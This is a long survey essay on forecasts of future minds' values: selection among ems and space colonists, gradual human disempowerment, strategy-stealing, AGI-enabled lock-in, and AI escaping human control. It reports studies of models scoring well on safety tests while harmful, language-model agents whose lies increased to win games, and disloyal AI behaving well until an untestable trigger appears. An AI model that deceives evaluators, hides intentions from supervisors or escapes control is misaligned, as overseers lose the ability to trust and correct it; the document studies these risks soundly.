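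Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* starts from the same economics but allows much less variety. He assumes that engineers can copy a brain into software without understanding it well enough to redesign it, so the copies, or ems, keep human personalities. Employers who need another lawyer can copy the best one available, and they will keep copying until an extra copy earns little more than it costs to run. Wages therefore fall close to subsistence, and most ems are copies of a small number of unusually productive people. They work most of the time, but they still have friends, gossip and take pride in their jobs. Bostrom's uploads lose these things because they can take their minds apart and recombine the pieces. If Hanson is right that this would be difficult, selection is limited to kinds of people who already exist, at least until someone learns how to redesign a mind.

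### Colonists at the frontier

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson applied selection to the settlement of space. Colonists leave Earth for nearby stars, use the resources there to build more ships, and send those to stars farther out. Nobody owns the stars ahead, so whoever arrives first gets the resources. Some colonists stop to enjoy what they have found, and others turn almost all of it into faster ships. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge will descend from those who put speed first, and Hanson expects them to value mainly whatever keeps them there. They may burn most of the resources they pass to reach the next star slightly sooner.

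Buhler generalises this into the claim that, other things being equal, the most powerful civilisations will have values that favour expansion. He considers the claim almost trivial but the size of the effect very uncertain. He thinks selection within a civilisation matters much more than selection between civilisations, unless one set of values takes permanent control early. He expects concern about suffering to be selected against, because colonists who only want to maximise happiness can set off at once, while those who fear causing suffering will first spend time working out how to avoid it and may decide not to go.

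Selection might also shape attitudes to risk, which would give forecasters something fairly specific to predict. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson argues that selection favours creatures with logarithmic preferences about the success of their whole lineage, so they would be indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of doubling or halving its resources. He reasons that growth multiplies over time. For example, a gamble that triples a lineage's resources half the time and cuts them to a fifth the other half has an average gain of 60%, but one win and one loss leave the lineage with 3 × 0.2, or 60%, of what it had. A lineage that keeps taking this gamble with everything it owns will almost certainly dwindle away. Hanson concludes that the survivors will be terrified of global catastrophes but indifferent to contests between members of the same lineage. Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI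 and the long-run future, disagrees. He thinks such creatures would value resources almost in proportion to the fraction of the accessible universe they obtained, which would make them close to neutral about risk.

### Economies that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could begin much sooner, with ordinary companies and governments. It argues that economies now serve people fairly well largely because they need people as workers and consumers. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most of the money would stop going to workers, who would then have less to spend and less influence over what the economy produces.

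A company may have to take part even if it does not want this to happen. Managers who insist on checking every decision will be slower than competitors who let AI systems decide. Employers can run AI workers day and night, copy them for the price of computing power, and avoid payroll taxes and minimum wages. As people begin to expect machines to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes the machines more necessary. Governments could in principle step in, but a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that gain from the change can spend some of their new wealth on influencing policy and public opinion.

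Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while their role in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

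The argument fills a gap in Sutton's case for succession, which did not explain why AI systems would stop working for their owners. It does not require any AI system to rebel or even seek power. The forecast is still conditional. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, which would be false if all the major powers agreed on the same restrictions and kept to them.

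Human values could still prevail even if people lose their jobs and their votes count for little. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will be hopeless competitors at nearly every kind of work once technology is advanced enough. AI systems could still make money and fight wars on their behalf and hand over the proceeds. If this worked, competition would shift the work to AI systems, but the work would still serve human values.

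### Competing now and spending later

The main objection to the whole view, made by Shulman and by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extends this idea. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) summarises the objection sympathetically. Any agent that cares about the distant future, whatever it wants, has a reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking them. So until the competition ends, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people will behave much like one that wants to fill it with copies of itself, and selection will favour neither.

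Shulman imagined two civilisations that set out to colonise an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can send probes that are almost as fast as the Locusts' but carry an additional instruction to turn to welfare once there is nothing left to claim. A probe already has to carry an AI system, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge, and most of its mass is machinery and fuel, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Digital copies can also check themselves against one another for errors, so the instruction need not mutate along the way. Hanson accepted much of this in his reply, but said that the strategy would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

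Christiano tries to explain why history looks so different. Animals follow drives that persisted because they happened to lead to more offspring, rather than planning for distant goals. Humans can plan, but their children don't fully share their values. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, since it has to hire from the general population, and its new staff gradually pull it towards ordinary opinion. Software minds that could plan far ahead and copy their values exactly would avoid both problems.

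On this account, selection still changes something, because it favours patience. If two funds both earn 3% a year, and one spends 2% of its wealth each year while the other spends 0.5%, the ratio of the thriftier fund's wealth to the other's will grow about 90-fold over 300 years. This holds whether the thriftier fund exists to support opera or to build more funds. Christiano expects preferences about one's own near future to lose most of their influence, and preferences about the distant future to gain it. He thinks the latter are fairly altruistic, so he expects a more altruistic world than today's, the opposite of what Bostrom feared. The objection therefore denies that competition favours selfish values, but it can still support a forecast of considerable change in which values have power.

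Tomasik agrees that strategic altruists might survive but doubts that they would win. Companies and wealthy people already plan well enough to gain political influence, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Altruists might try to get ahead by shaping AGI, but rich egoists would invest in AGI companies too. An egoist who expects to live for a billion years also has reason to be patient. Tomasik therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value and the mix of motives among the powerful to be something like today's.

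Tomasik also warns that it is easy to construct convincing theoretical arguments for contradictory conclusions on this subject, and he prefers to start from how things are now. That is sensible for the year 2500, his example, but seems less useful for a million years from now, when there may be no elites of the present kind to compare with. He also points out that values change even where selection is weak, which applies to both sides. Removing selection therefore wouldn't be enough to keep values where they are. Some religious rules plainly affect how many children people have, as when the Shakers forbade procreation, but most of the change in people's values over recent centuries had little to do with who left more descendants.

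### Where the objection could fail

Christiano's argument rests on what he calls strategy-stealing, the idea that one agent can copy whatever works for another. Carlsmith accepts that this would protect many values if it held, and asks when it would fail to hold. He asks this about goodness, but we can ask it about any particular value, such as concern for the weak, without deciding whether that value is good.

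Carlsmith first sets aside a problem that people often confuse with this one. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, and in a race to colonise space, both might prefer to burn fewer stars. Both would gain from an agreement, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people make and keep such agreements. But an agreement doesn't help when one side likes what the other wants to avoid. His example is agents with "locust-like" values, who want to consume resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. An agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips will at least want some galaxies left over, but locusts will burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody can offer them anything that would persuade them to stop.

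Whether a speed advantage matters depends on its size. Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same time from home stars 10 light-years apart, and their ships can pass freely through each other's territory. In the direction away from its rival, the slower civilisation has a lead of 10 light-years. If the rival is 1% faster, it catches up after 1,000 light-years and claims everything beyond. If it is faster by one part in a trillion, it needs 10 trillion light-years to catch up, but the expansion of the universe puts everything more than a few billion light-years away out of reach. The advantage would therefore have to be at least about one part in a billion to matter. The advantage in Shulman's example of slightly heavier probes is well below this, while the advantage in Carlsmith's example of burned galaxies is far above it.

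Shulman answers part of this by arguing that the Eudaimonians would also burn stars, as long as the extra speed gained them more stars than they burned. They could stop when the universe was nearly full, because there would be nothing left to race for. The Locusts would have an advantage only where burning stars gained too little to be worthwhile for anyone with another use for them. Nobody knows how large that advantage would be, since it depends on engineering that doesn't exist.

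Carlsmith also lists less exotic ways in which strategy-stealing could fail:

- Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and their rivals do not.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, which some agents want to avoid more than they want to win.
- Agents who care about frail biological humans have to protect them, and enemies can use this against them.
- Preventing one's values from drifting costs something, so agents who don't mind drift save the expense.
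- Some values may be easier to persuade others of.
- Agents who don't stop to think may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

Drift is a difficulty for Christiano's argument, which depends on agents still wanting the same thing when the time comes to use their resources. Carlsmith adds that minds may come to value useful things for their own sake. For example, an agent may gather power to support the arts, but after enough rounds of competition its successors may value power for itself.

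The objection also holds only if the race ends. If colonists can defend a galaxy with few resources, they can stop competing once they own one. If attackers have the advantage, owners have to keep building weapons as long as there is anyone to fear, and may never put their resources into happy lives or opera. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and therefore estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the value of the future by only about 20%. The 80% is little more than an intuition, since no one has fought a war between stars. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence will dominate, and that their confidence surprises him.

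If the locusts did win, we couldn't say exactly what they'd be like. They would probably be highly intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If so, a locust world would contain plenty of consciousness. The locusts might also differ from one another. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so there may be no single best competitor for evolution to converge on.

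A world full of power-seeking minds would not necessarily show that natural selection had shaped them. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can explain advanced AI, notes that many goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources even if natural selection never acted on it. Minds that compete hard might therefore be products of selection or patient planners of the kind Shulman describes. An outside observer might not be able to tell which they are until they begin using the resources they have gathered.

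### Selection on the values of AI systems

Two 2026 studies tried to examine selection on AI systems' values more directly. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models, each just a collection of abstract "beliefs". Each belief had one number for how well it scored on a safety test and another for how much good or harm it did in the world. Models that scored better left more copies in the next generation, and harm affected survival only through the test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but scores well, so the word does not imply that anything is trying to deceive.

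In the simplest version, the result depended on the correlation between score and value, which Eicher writes as ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

This share is 25% if the test reveals nothing about value (ρ = 0) and zero if it reveals everything (ρ = 1). After selection, it averaged 34.7% over 50 runs at ρ = 0 and zero at ρ = 1. Average test scores were about 0.4 throughout, so the tester could not have told from the scores alone which population was harmful. Harsher selection made populations settle faster but had little effect on where they settled.

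In another version, beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The rise was smaller than these figures suggest, because the other clusters also contained some harmful beliefs that scored well, so the true starting share was above 10%. Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average value when used alone. Making evaluators steadily better at detecting harm reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining the two and adding random mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised average value. Eicher concludes that this combination also improved test scores, but the paper's results show no significant change in them.

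Much of this follows from how Eicher set up the simulation. Selecting for a score that is a poor guide to value produces high scores and uncertain value. The simulation helps show how large the effect might be and which remedies might interact, but its beliefs are independent, their values are mostly fixed from the start, and all the evaluators are alike. We can't use the percentages to estimate how many deceptive beliefs real AI systems will have.

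The other project used real language models to study what its author calls value dynamics, or how values change when AI systems help to generate and select their own training data. The author trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the author trained the model on those. The author then used separate prompts to measure how strongly the model still showed the value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

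The study used the mathematics of animal breeding to predict each round's change from how much the six answers varied and how closely the judge's preferences correlated with the value. If answers have a spread of 0.3 and the correlation is 0.5, the answers the judge keeps should score 0.15 higher than the average answer, and training should move the model about that far. Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and correlation accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept and average answers. Forecasts of a run's final value from first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the movement came early, and the value then levelled off.

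The author also steered the process. In one run the model had come to strongly favor gambles, and replacing its judge with one that always chose the safer answer reversed the trend. In another, a value had stopped changing because all the answers were alike, and adding answers from the original model made it change again. Each of these was a single experiment. The project took five weeks, covered two small models and two narrow values, and measured one of those values by asking models about their own coding habits. Its forecasts were least reliable where the judge's agreement with the value drifted during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others, which suggests that predicting values over thousands of generations would be difficult.

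In both projects somebody decides what to select for, as a dog breeder does, whereas nobody decides this in a competition for resources. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to such competition, because its language-model agents revised their strategies to win against others. Where the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as its lies became more frequent and more intense. Where the rules didn't mention deception, agents ended up behaving much as if it were allowed. But these agents were learning tactics for a particular task, and we may not be able to infer much from those tactics about what an agent would do after it had won.

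None of these experiments tests Shulman and Christiano's objection. A test would need agents that have different long-term goals and can foresee the selection, and a final period in which the winners could spend what they had gained. If the agents' goals survived equally well until that period, this would be some evidence for the objection. If the agents that cared least about spending had taken over by then, the result would support Hanson, though only for a race much shorter and simpler than the settlement of a galaxy.

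## The view that one order will become permanent

Competition shapes future minds only while nobody can stop it. A power without rivals could forbid a race to settle other stars, or tax the fastest-growing lineages until they had no advantage. If it could also stay in power, its early aims might determine what happens for as long as it lasted. A forecast of a permanent order therefore needs evidence both that some order will gain control and that it will last.

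### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as an order with one power at the top. That power can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

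A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Some of Bostrom's other examples don't look like states. A superintelligent machine might guarantee everyone's security and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it. A moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once it had enough followers and they could easily detect cheats, everyone else would benefit from joining. If the code was detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world did, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, although nobody was in charge. He would say the same if every advanced culture came to share the same basic values.

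We can therefore infer little about life inside a singleton from a forecast of one. A singleton could include many groups with different aims. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral. All of them could solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races. But a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy.

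Bostrom thinks Earth-originating intelligence is more likely than not to form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of foragers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. The trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also expects better surveillance and AI to make a singleton easier to form, though cryptography could make some kinds harder. A state or company with a big enough lead in AI might stop others from catching up, or a terrible war might persuade people to accept a world authority, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He does not predict that a singleton would last, saying only that it might be perpetually stable.

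### How AGI could keep an order in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*. They imagine an institution that has no military or economic rival, at least for now, and wants to pursue some goal indefinitely, such as honouring a particular religion, banning certain weapons or keeping major decisions democratic.

The institution first has to store its goal exactly. Written rules don't cover everything, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, the institution could store whole minds, such as emulations of its founders or AI systems that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with them. Such minds are digital data, so copies can check one another for errors, like the probes in Shulman's example. If the copies are far apart, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

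Even a perfectly stored mind might change its values once it is running, because it has to learn about the world to be useful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart the original mind whenever an important question arose and tell it only what it needed to know. Its answer might depend on how the case was explained, so the institution could start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders and follow the majority. A mind doing research can't be restarted every day, but copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise its work and approve each new design.

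AI systems don't age, so an institution that ran on them would never have to hand power to a new generation. Keeping copies in many places would protect the systems from accidents and assassins.

Even an immortal ruler normally depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can change sides. AI systems that shared the institution's goal could do these jobs instead. This requires solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban anything more competitive. The AI's values would need to be close to its makers' values but would not need to be identical.

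Finally, the institution has to survive shocks from outside. Natural disasters big enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and the main danger from them is dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. AI systems with another source of energy could wait for it to settle. To prevent rebellion, the institution would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle space on their own. The surveillance this requires would take few resources if loyal AI systems far outnumbered everyone else. Alien civilisations are the one outside threat the institution might not withstand, because they might already be stronger when it met them.

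Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside shocks solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and that those goals can be kept from drifting, because they can't rule out every source of change. Testing might also miss a disloyal AI system, which could behave well until it saw something its testers had no way to produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Supervisors would have to watch the system closely whenever anything unprecedented appeared, or learn to read its intentions from its internal computations.

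A very cautious institution could ban any philosophy that unsettled its judges, or halt technological change altogether. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But if it halted technology too early, it could never leave Earth and would end when the planet became uninhabitable. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

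### How small the risks have to be

If an order has the same chance p of failing every year, its chance of lasting a million years is (1 − p)^1,000,000. For this to be 50%, p must be about 0.693 ÷ 1,000,000, or 7 in 10 million. An institution with a yearly risk of 0.4%, almost 6,000 times higher, has an even chance of lasting about 170 years.

Keeping several copies can reduce one kind of risk very quickly. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding mind and does what the majority recommends. Each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others. The majority is corrupt if three, four or five copies are, and the chance of this is

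10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

If the 1% is a yearly risk and the institution repairs every copy at the end of each year, five copies give it an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years. Seven copies raise this to about 2 million years.

If there is also a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that something corrupts every copy at once, the yearly risk of a corrupt majority rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. That is about a hundred times higher than before, and it gives the institution an even chance of failing within about 700 years. The cause might be a flaw in the original, or an argument that convinces all the copies because they think alike. Having seven copies, or seven thousand, would make almost no difference.

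Finnveden and colleagues accept that only small hardware faults are independent errors. A meteor that hits a computer damages everything stored in it. Keeping copies far apart solves that problem, but it doesn't fix a flaw that all the copies share. Presenting arguments in different sequences might expose some shared flaws, and a founder who worried about the rest could store several kinds of mind instead of copies of one, though these minds might disagree about what the goal was. Whether an order could last a million years therefore depends much more on shared errors than on how many copies it keeps.

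### From feasible to likely

Even if such an institution is feasible, nobody may choose to build one. Every country could feasibly abolish its army, and very few have.

Finnveden and colleagues argue briefly that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the probability is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000. This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink toward zero and that the order never dissolves once it has formed. In defence of the first assumption, they say that if all the stable states now open to us became permanently unlikely, that would itself be a kind of stability. But this makes the claim much weaker, because a world permanently split among a thousand rival powers would satisfy it, and few people would call that a single order.

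Some people would clearly want a lasting order. Dictators have wanted one, libertarians might want permanent protection from interference, and many groups would like to make sure that nobody ever uses certain weapons. AGI could also speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to keep power for a normal lifetime. Once they had built those institutions, making them more stable might take few extra resources. Finnveden and colleagues regard getting rival powers to agree as a bigger obstacle than the resources required. They also allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change, even if they changed their minds.

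Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. According to a summary of Karnofsky (2021), *Weak point in "most important century"*, technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, population change and natural events, but competition between societies might still cause change. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, finds it unclear how likely an advanced civilisation is to preserve its goals, and adds that values may drift a long way before anything preserves them. Someone could therefore be confident that a permanent order will eventually arise and still have very little idea which goals it would serve.

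### MacAskill's mechanisms

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closer to a forecast in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can change course, whereas rulers may be able to but never want to.

Several of the mechanisms MacAskill describes would give people more control over what comes after them. A government could build an AI system to enforce its constitution and keep copies of the original to check later versions. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would uphold it.

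Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator who could design citizens to agree with him might not need police. People could also edit their own minds. A zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, and others might do the same under social pressure.

Other mechanisms would remove sources of disruption. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent, and a country that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals. But MacAskill does not think permanence requires a single dominant power. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners can keep them, and the initial division of space may last. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft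 to every star system in the galaxy and to the galaxies beyond, so people might divide up space soon after they have advanced AI.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection would still determine the outcome. It seems that they would, unless defence is much easier than attack.

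An order could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can keep power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It can make the government permanent only if the yearly risk of losing power falls faster than the periods lengthen. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, however long the period is. A million years takes 17 periods, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

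MacAskill expects this soon because of AI. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the site Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100. In the Forethought summary he gave a chance of over 1 in 3 that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years. In such an explosion, capabilities would grow at an accelerating rate, and he thinks even a small lead could make one country or alliance far stronger than all the others.

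He also expects those in power to use the opportunity. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III set out to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. His crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. This is good evidence that the powerful try to make their values last and can destroy a rival creed. But it doesn't show that they can preserve their own, since much of northern Europe left the Catholic Church two centuries later.

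### A third of the variance

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely its possible values spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Suppose there are only two possible futures, one worth 100 points and one worth nothing, and each has a 50% chance. The average is 50 and the variance is 50², or 2,500. If events this century move the chance of the better future to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660, which is about a third lower. Someone in 2100 would then know much more than we do about which future will happen, but could still easily be wrong.

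MacAskill's estimate depends on values as well as predictions. Suppose this century settles only which of two religions a permanent world order will enforce. Carla belongs to one of them and rates the outcomes at 100 and 0, so settling the matter removes all the variance for her. Dev rates both outcomes at 20, so for him there was no variance to remove. They could agree about every future event and still disagree about the estimate.

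A descriptive forecast would instead give a probability, such as the chance that a well-informed observer in 2100 could say with 90% confidence which religion most minds would practise a million years later. MacAskill's third can't be converted into such a probability, because it could result either from many small changes in the odds or from a modest chance that a single event settles everything.

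### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson had already criticized an earlier version of the argument, in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he says that immortality is not enough to give anyone control of the world or stable values. Many immortals could compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but people keep altering it and it tends to decay. Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

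This is a good reply to anyone who infers permanence from immortality alone. But Finnveden and colleagues don't need an AI system's values to be stored separately from its knowledge. They allow that the two may be mixed, and rely on supervision and on resetting the system to a saved copy, which a city can't do with its founders. Whether resets would work is still disputed, since nobody has tried to run an institution this way.

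Hanson also says that only one scenario MacAskill mentions seems remotely capable of producing a takeover. In this scenario, which Hanson calls "foom", a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. He is sceptical of it. The later paper offers more routes, including treaties that AI systems enforce and a division of space among many owners. But its argument for a dominant country still relies on growth so fast that a small lead becomes decisive. Someone who expects new technology to spread quickly between countries, as most technologies have, should give that route a lower probability. The treaties don't depend on one country keeping a lead, but they require rival powers to agree.

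Hanson expects that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the most likely thing to upset a stable order, but they expect the first sighting to be billions of years away. Even then, contact might not end the order if neither side could take territory from the other. They add that about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen galaxies within reach of any traveller. An institution that controlled all of those would never encounter another civilisation from outside. Hanson's objection therefore counts against a forecast of trillions of years, but hardly at all against a forecast of one million, which would still be about 200 times as long as recorded history.

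In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a global order would decay from within. Software decays as programmers adapt it to new hardware and new customers, because they tangle together parts that used to be separate. Each change makes the next one harder, until somebody discards the whole system and starts again. He sees something similar in legal systems, ageing firms and empires. Industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving, but innovation falls when a very few firms dominate. Hanson doesn't claim to know which of these a world government would resemble.

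If decay comes from adaptation, an order that stopped adapting might avoid much of it. A firm's competitors would put it out of business if it stopped adapting, but a singleton has none. It would still have to repair its computers and power stations, and perhaps replace them as materials ran short. Decay therefore threatens an order that has to cross space and learn new things more than it threatens one that stagnates on Earth.

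Hanson thinks a world government is quite likely eventually. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says one based on present forms of government probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets determine the policies. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might suppress every rival and stay in power until its comfortable but shrinking population died out.

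Hanson also warns that efforts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill proposed that humanity reflect, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible, and that rules keep any one country or culture from taking over in the meantime. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself become the permanent order. MacAskill saw part of this difficulty, and wrote of a "lock-in paradox" in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a wider lock-in of values. So widespread fear of a permanent order doesn't clearly make one less likely.

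### Past regimes and religions

No past order has lasted anything like a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. MacAskill answers that past change need not continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that a permanent order is possible but gives no reason to expect one, because we don't know that history slows down as a roulette wheel does.

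A better answer is to ask why past regimes fell and whether those causes will remain. Bryan Caplan argues in a 2005 Econlib post that totalitarian states depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn demoralises them. He concludes that the great dangers are movement towards world government and technology that solves the succession problem.

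Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's later work, which found that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. These findings are compatible because Caplan's is about what a regime believes and Sandberg's is about who leads it. Still, Sandberg's result is a reason not to expect too much from removing one cause of change. Suppose a regime's yearly risk of 0.4% comes equally from old age, invasion, rebellion and new technology. Even if it eliminated three of these completely, the remaining 0.1% would give it only an even chance of lasting 700 years. To last a million years, it would have to eliminate nearly all the risk from every cause.

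Earlier regimes came nowhere near permanence, but we can't infer from their failures whether an order without foreign rivals, human soldiers or mortal leaders would do better, because no such order has existed. Direct evidence that one could last would also be hard to collect. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of failure was below 7 in 10 million, we would need about 4.3 million years of combined records without a single failure, such as a thousand such orders each surviving for 4,300 years.

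Religions may be a better comparison than states, because they have lasted longer than most states and MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether regimes do. Christians have preserved their central texts for well over a thousand years. Yet Tomasik points out that early Christians would probably regard many of today's liberal forms of Christianity as heretical. Some of the change came partly from new technology, such as the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. We also tend to judge how long religions last by the ones that survived, and forget the many that died out, such as Catharism.

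This record fits the claim by Finnveden and colleagues that a text can't settle new questions, which is why they want to store minds instead. It also gives Hanson some support, because believers who sincerely meant to preserve a message still changed how they understood it. Stored minds would have to learn about a changed world before judging it, and that might change their understanding too.

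## Possible minds, and the view that AI successors will have values nobody chose

An institution that relies on AI systems to preserve its goals must first give them those goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect people to fail at this. They forecast that AI systems will become more capable than humans, escape human control and use the Earth's resources for purposes nobody intended. Humans would die, but intelligence from Earth would survive as machines with values of their own.

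Values that nobody chose can still be good. Evolution gave humans love for their children, which nobody chose and most people are glad to have. We could test the forecast by asking an AI's developers to write down beforehand what it should pursue, then seeing what it does once nobody can stop it. If it pursues something that isn't on their list, the forecast is right about that AI, whether or not anyone likes the result.

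### The space of possible minds

The forecast depends partly on how different from us a mind could be. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued against drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He wanted researchers to survey what animals and computer programs can do and explain those abilities by the designs behind them. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman thought the space contained many discontinuities, or gaps between one kind of mind and another. The space also includes the minds of extraterrestrials and of creatures that could have evolved but never did, as Shanahan (2018) points out in *The Space of Possible Minds*, but a forecast for Earth can ignore most of those.

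Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ very much. A region around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than us but are still recognisably people, and a larger region around that contains everything such people might grow into. The rest of the map contains stranger minds, including AI systems too odd for either region. Yudkowsky says two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He therefore regards "What will AIs do?" as a trick question, because "AI" covers almost everything on the map outside the dot.

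Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. A computer stores a program as a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number, so each mind has its own number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines copying a mind whose favourite number is 7 and changing the favourite to 8, then to 9, and so on forever, so that each copy differs from all the others. He adds that a human mind has a limited number of possible states, so there must be minds too large for any human to understand fully.

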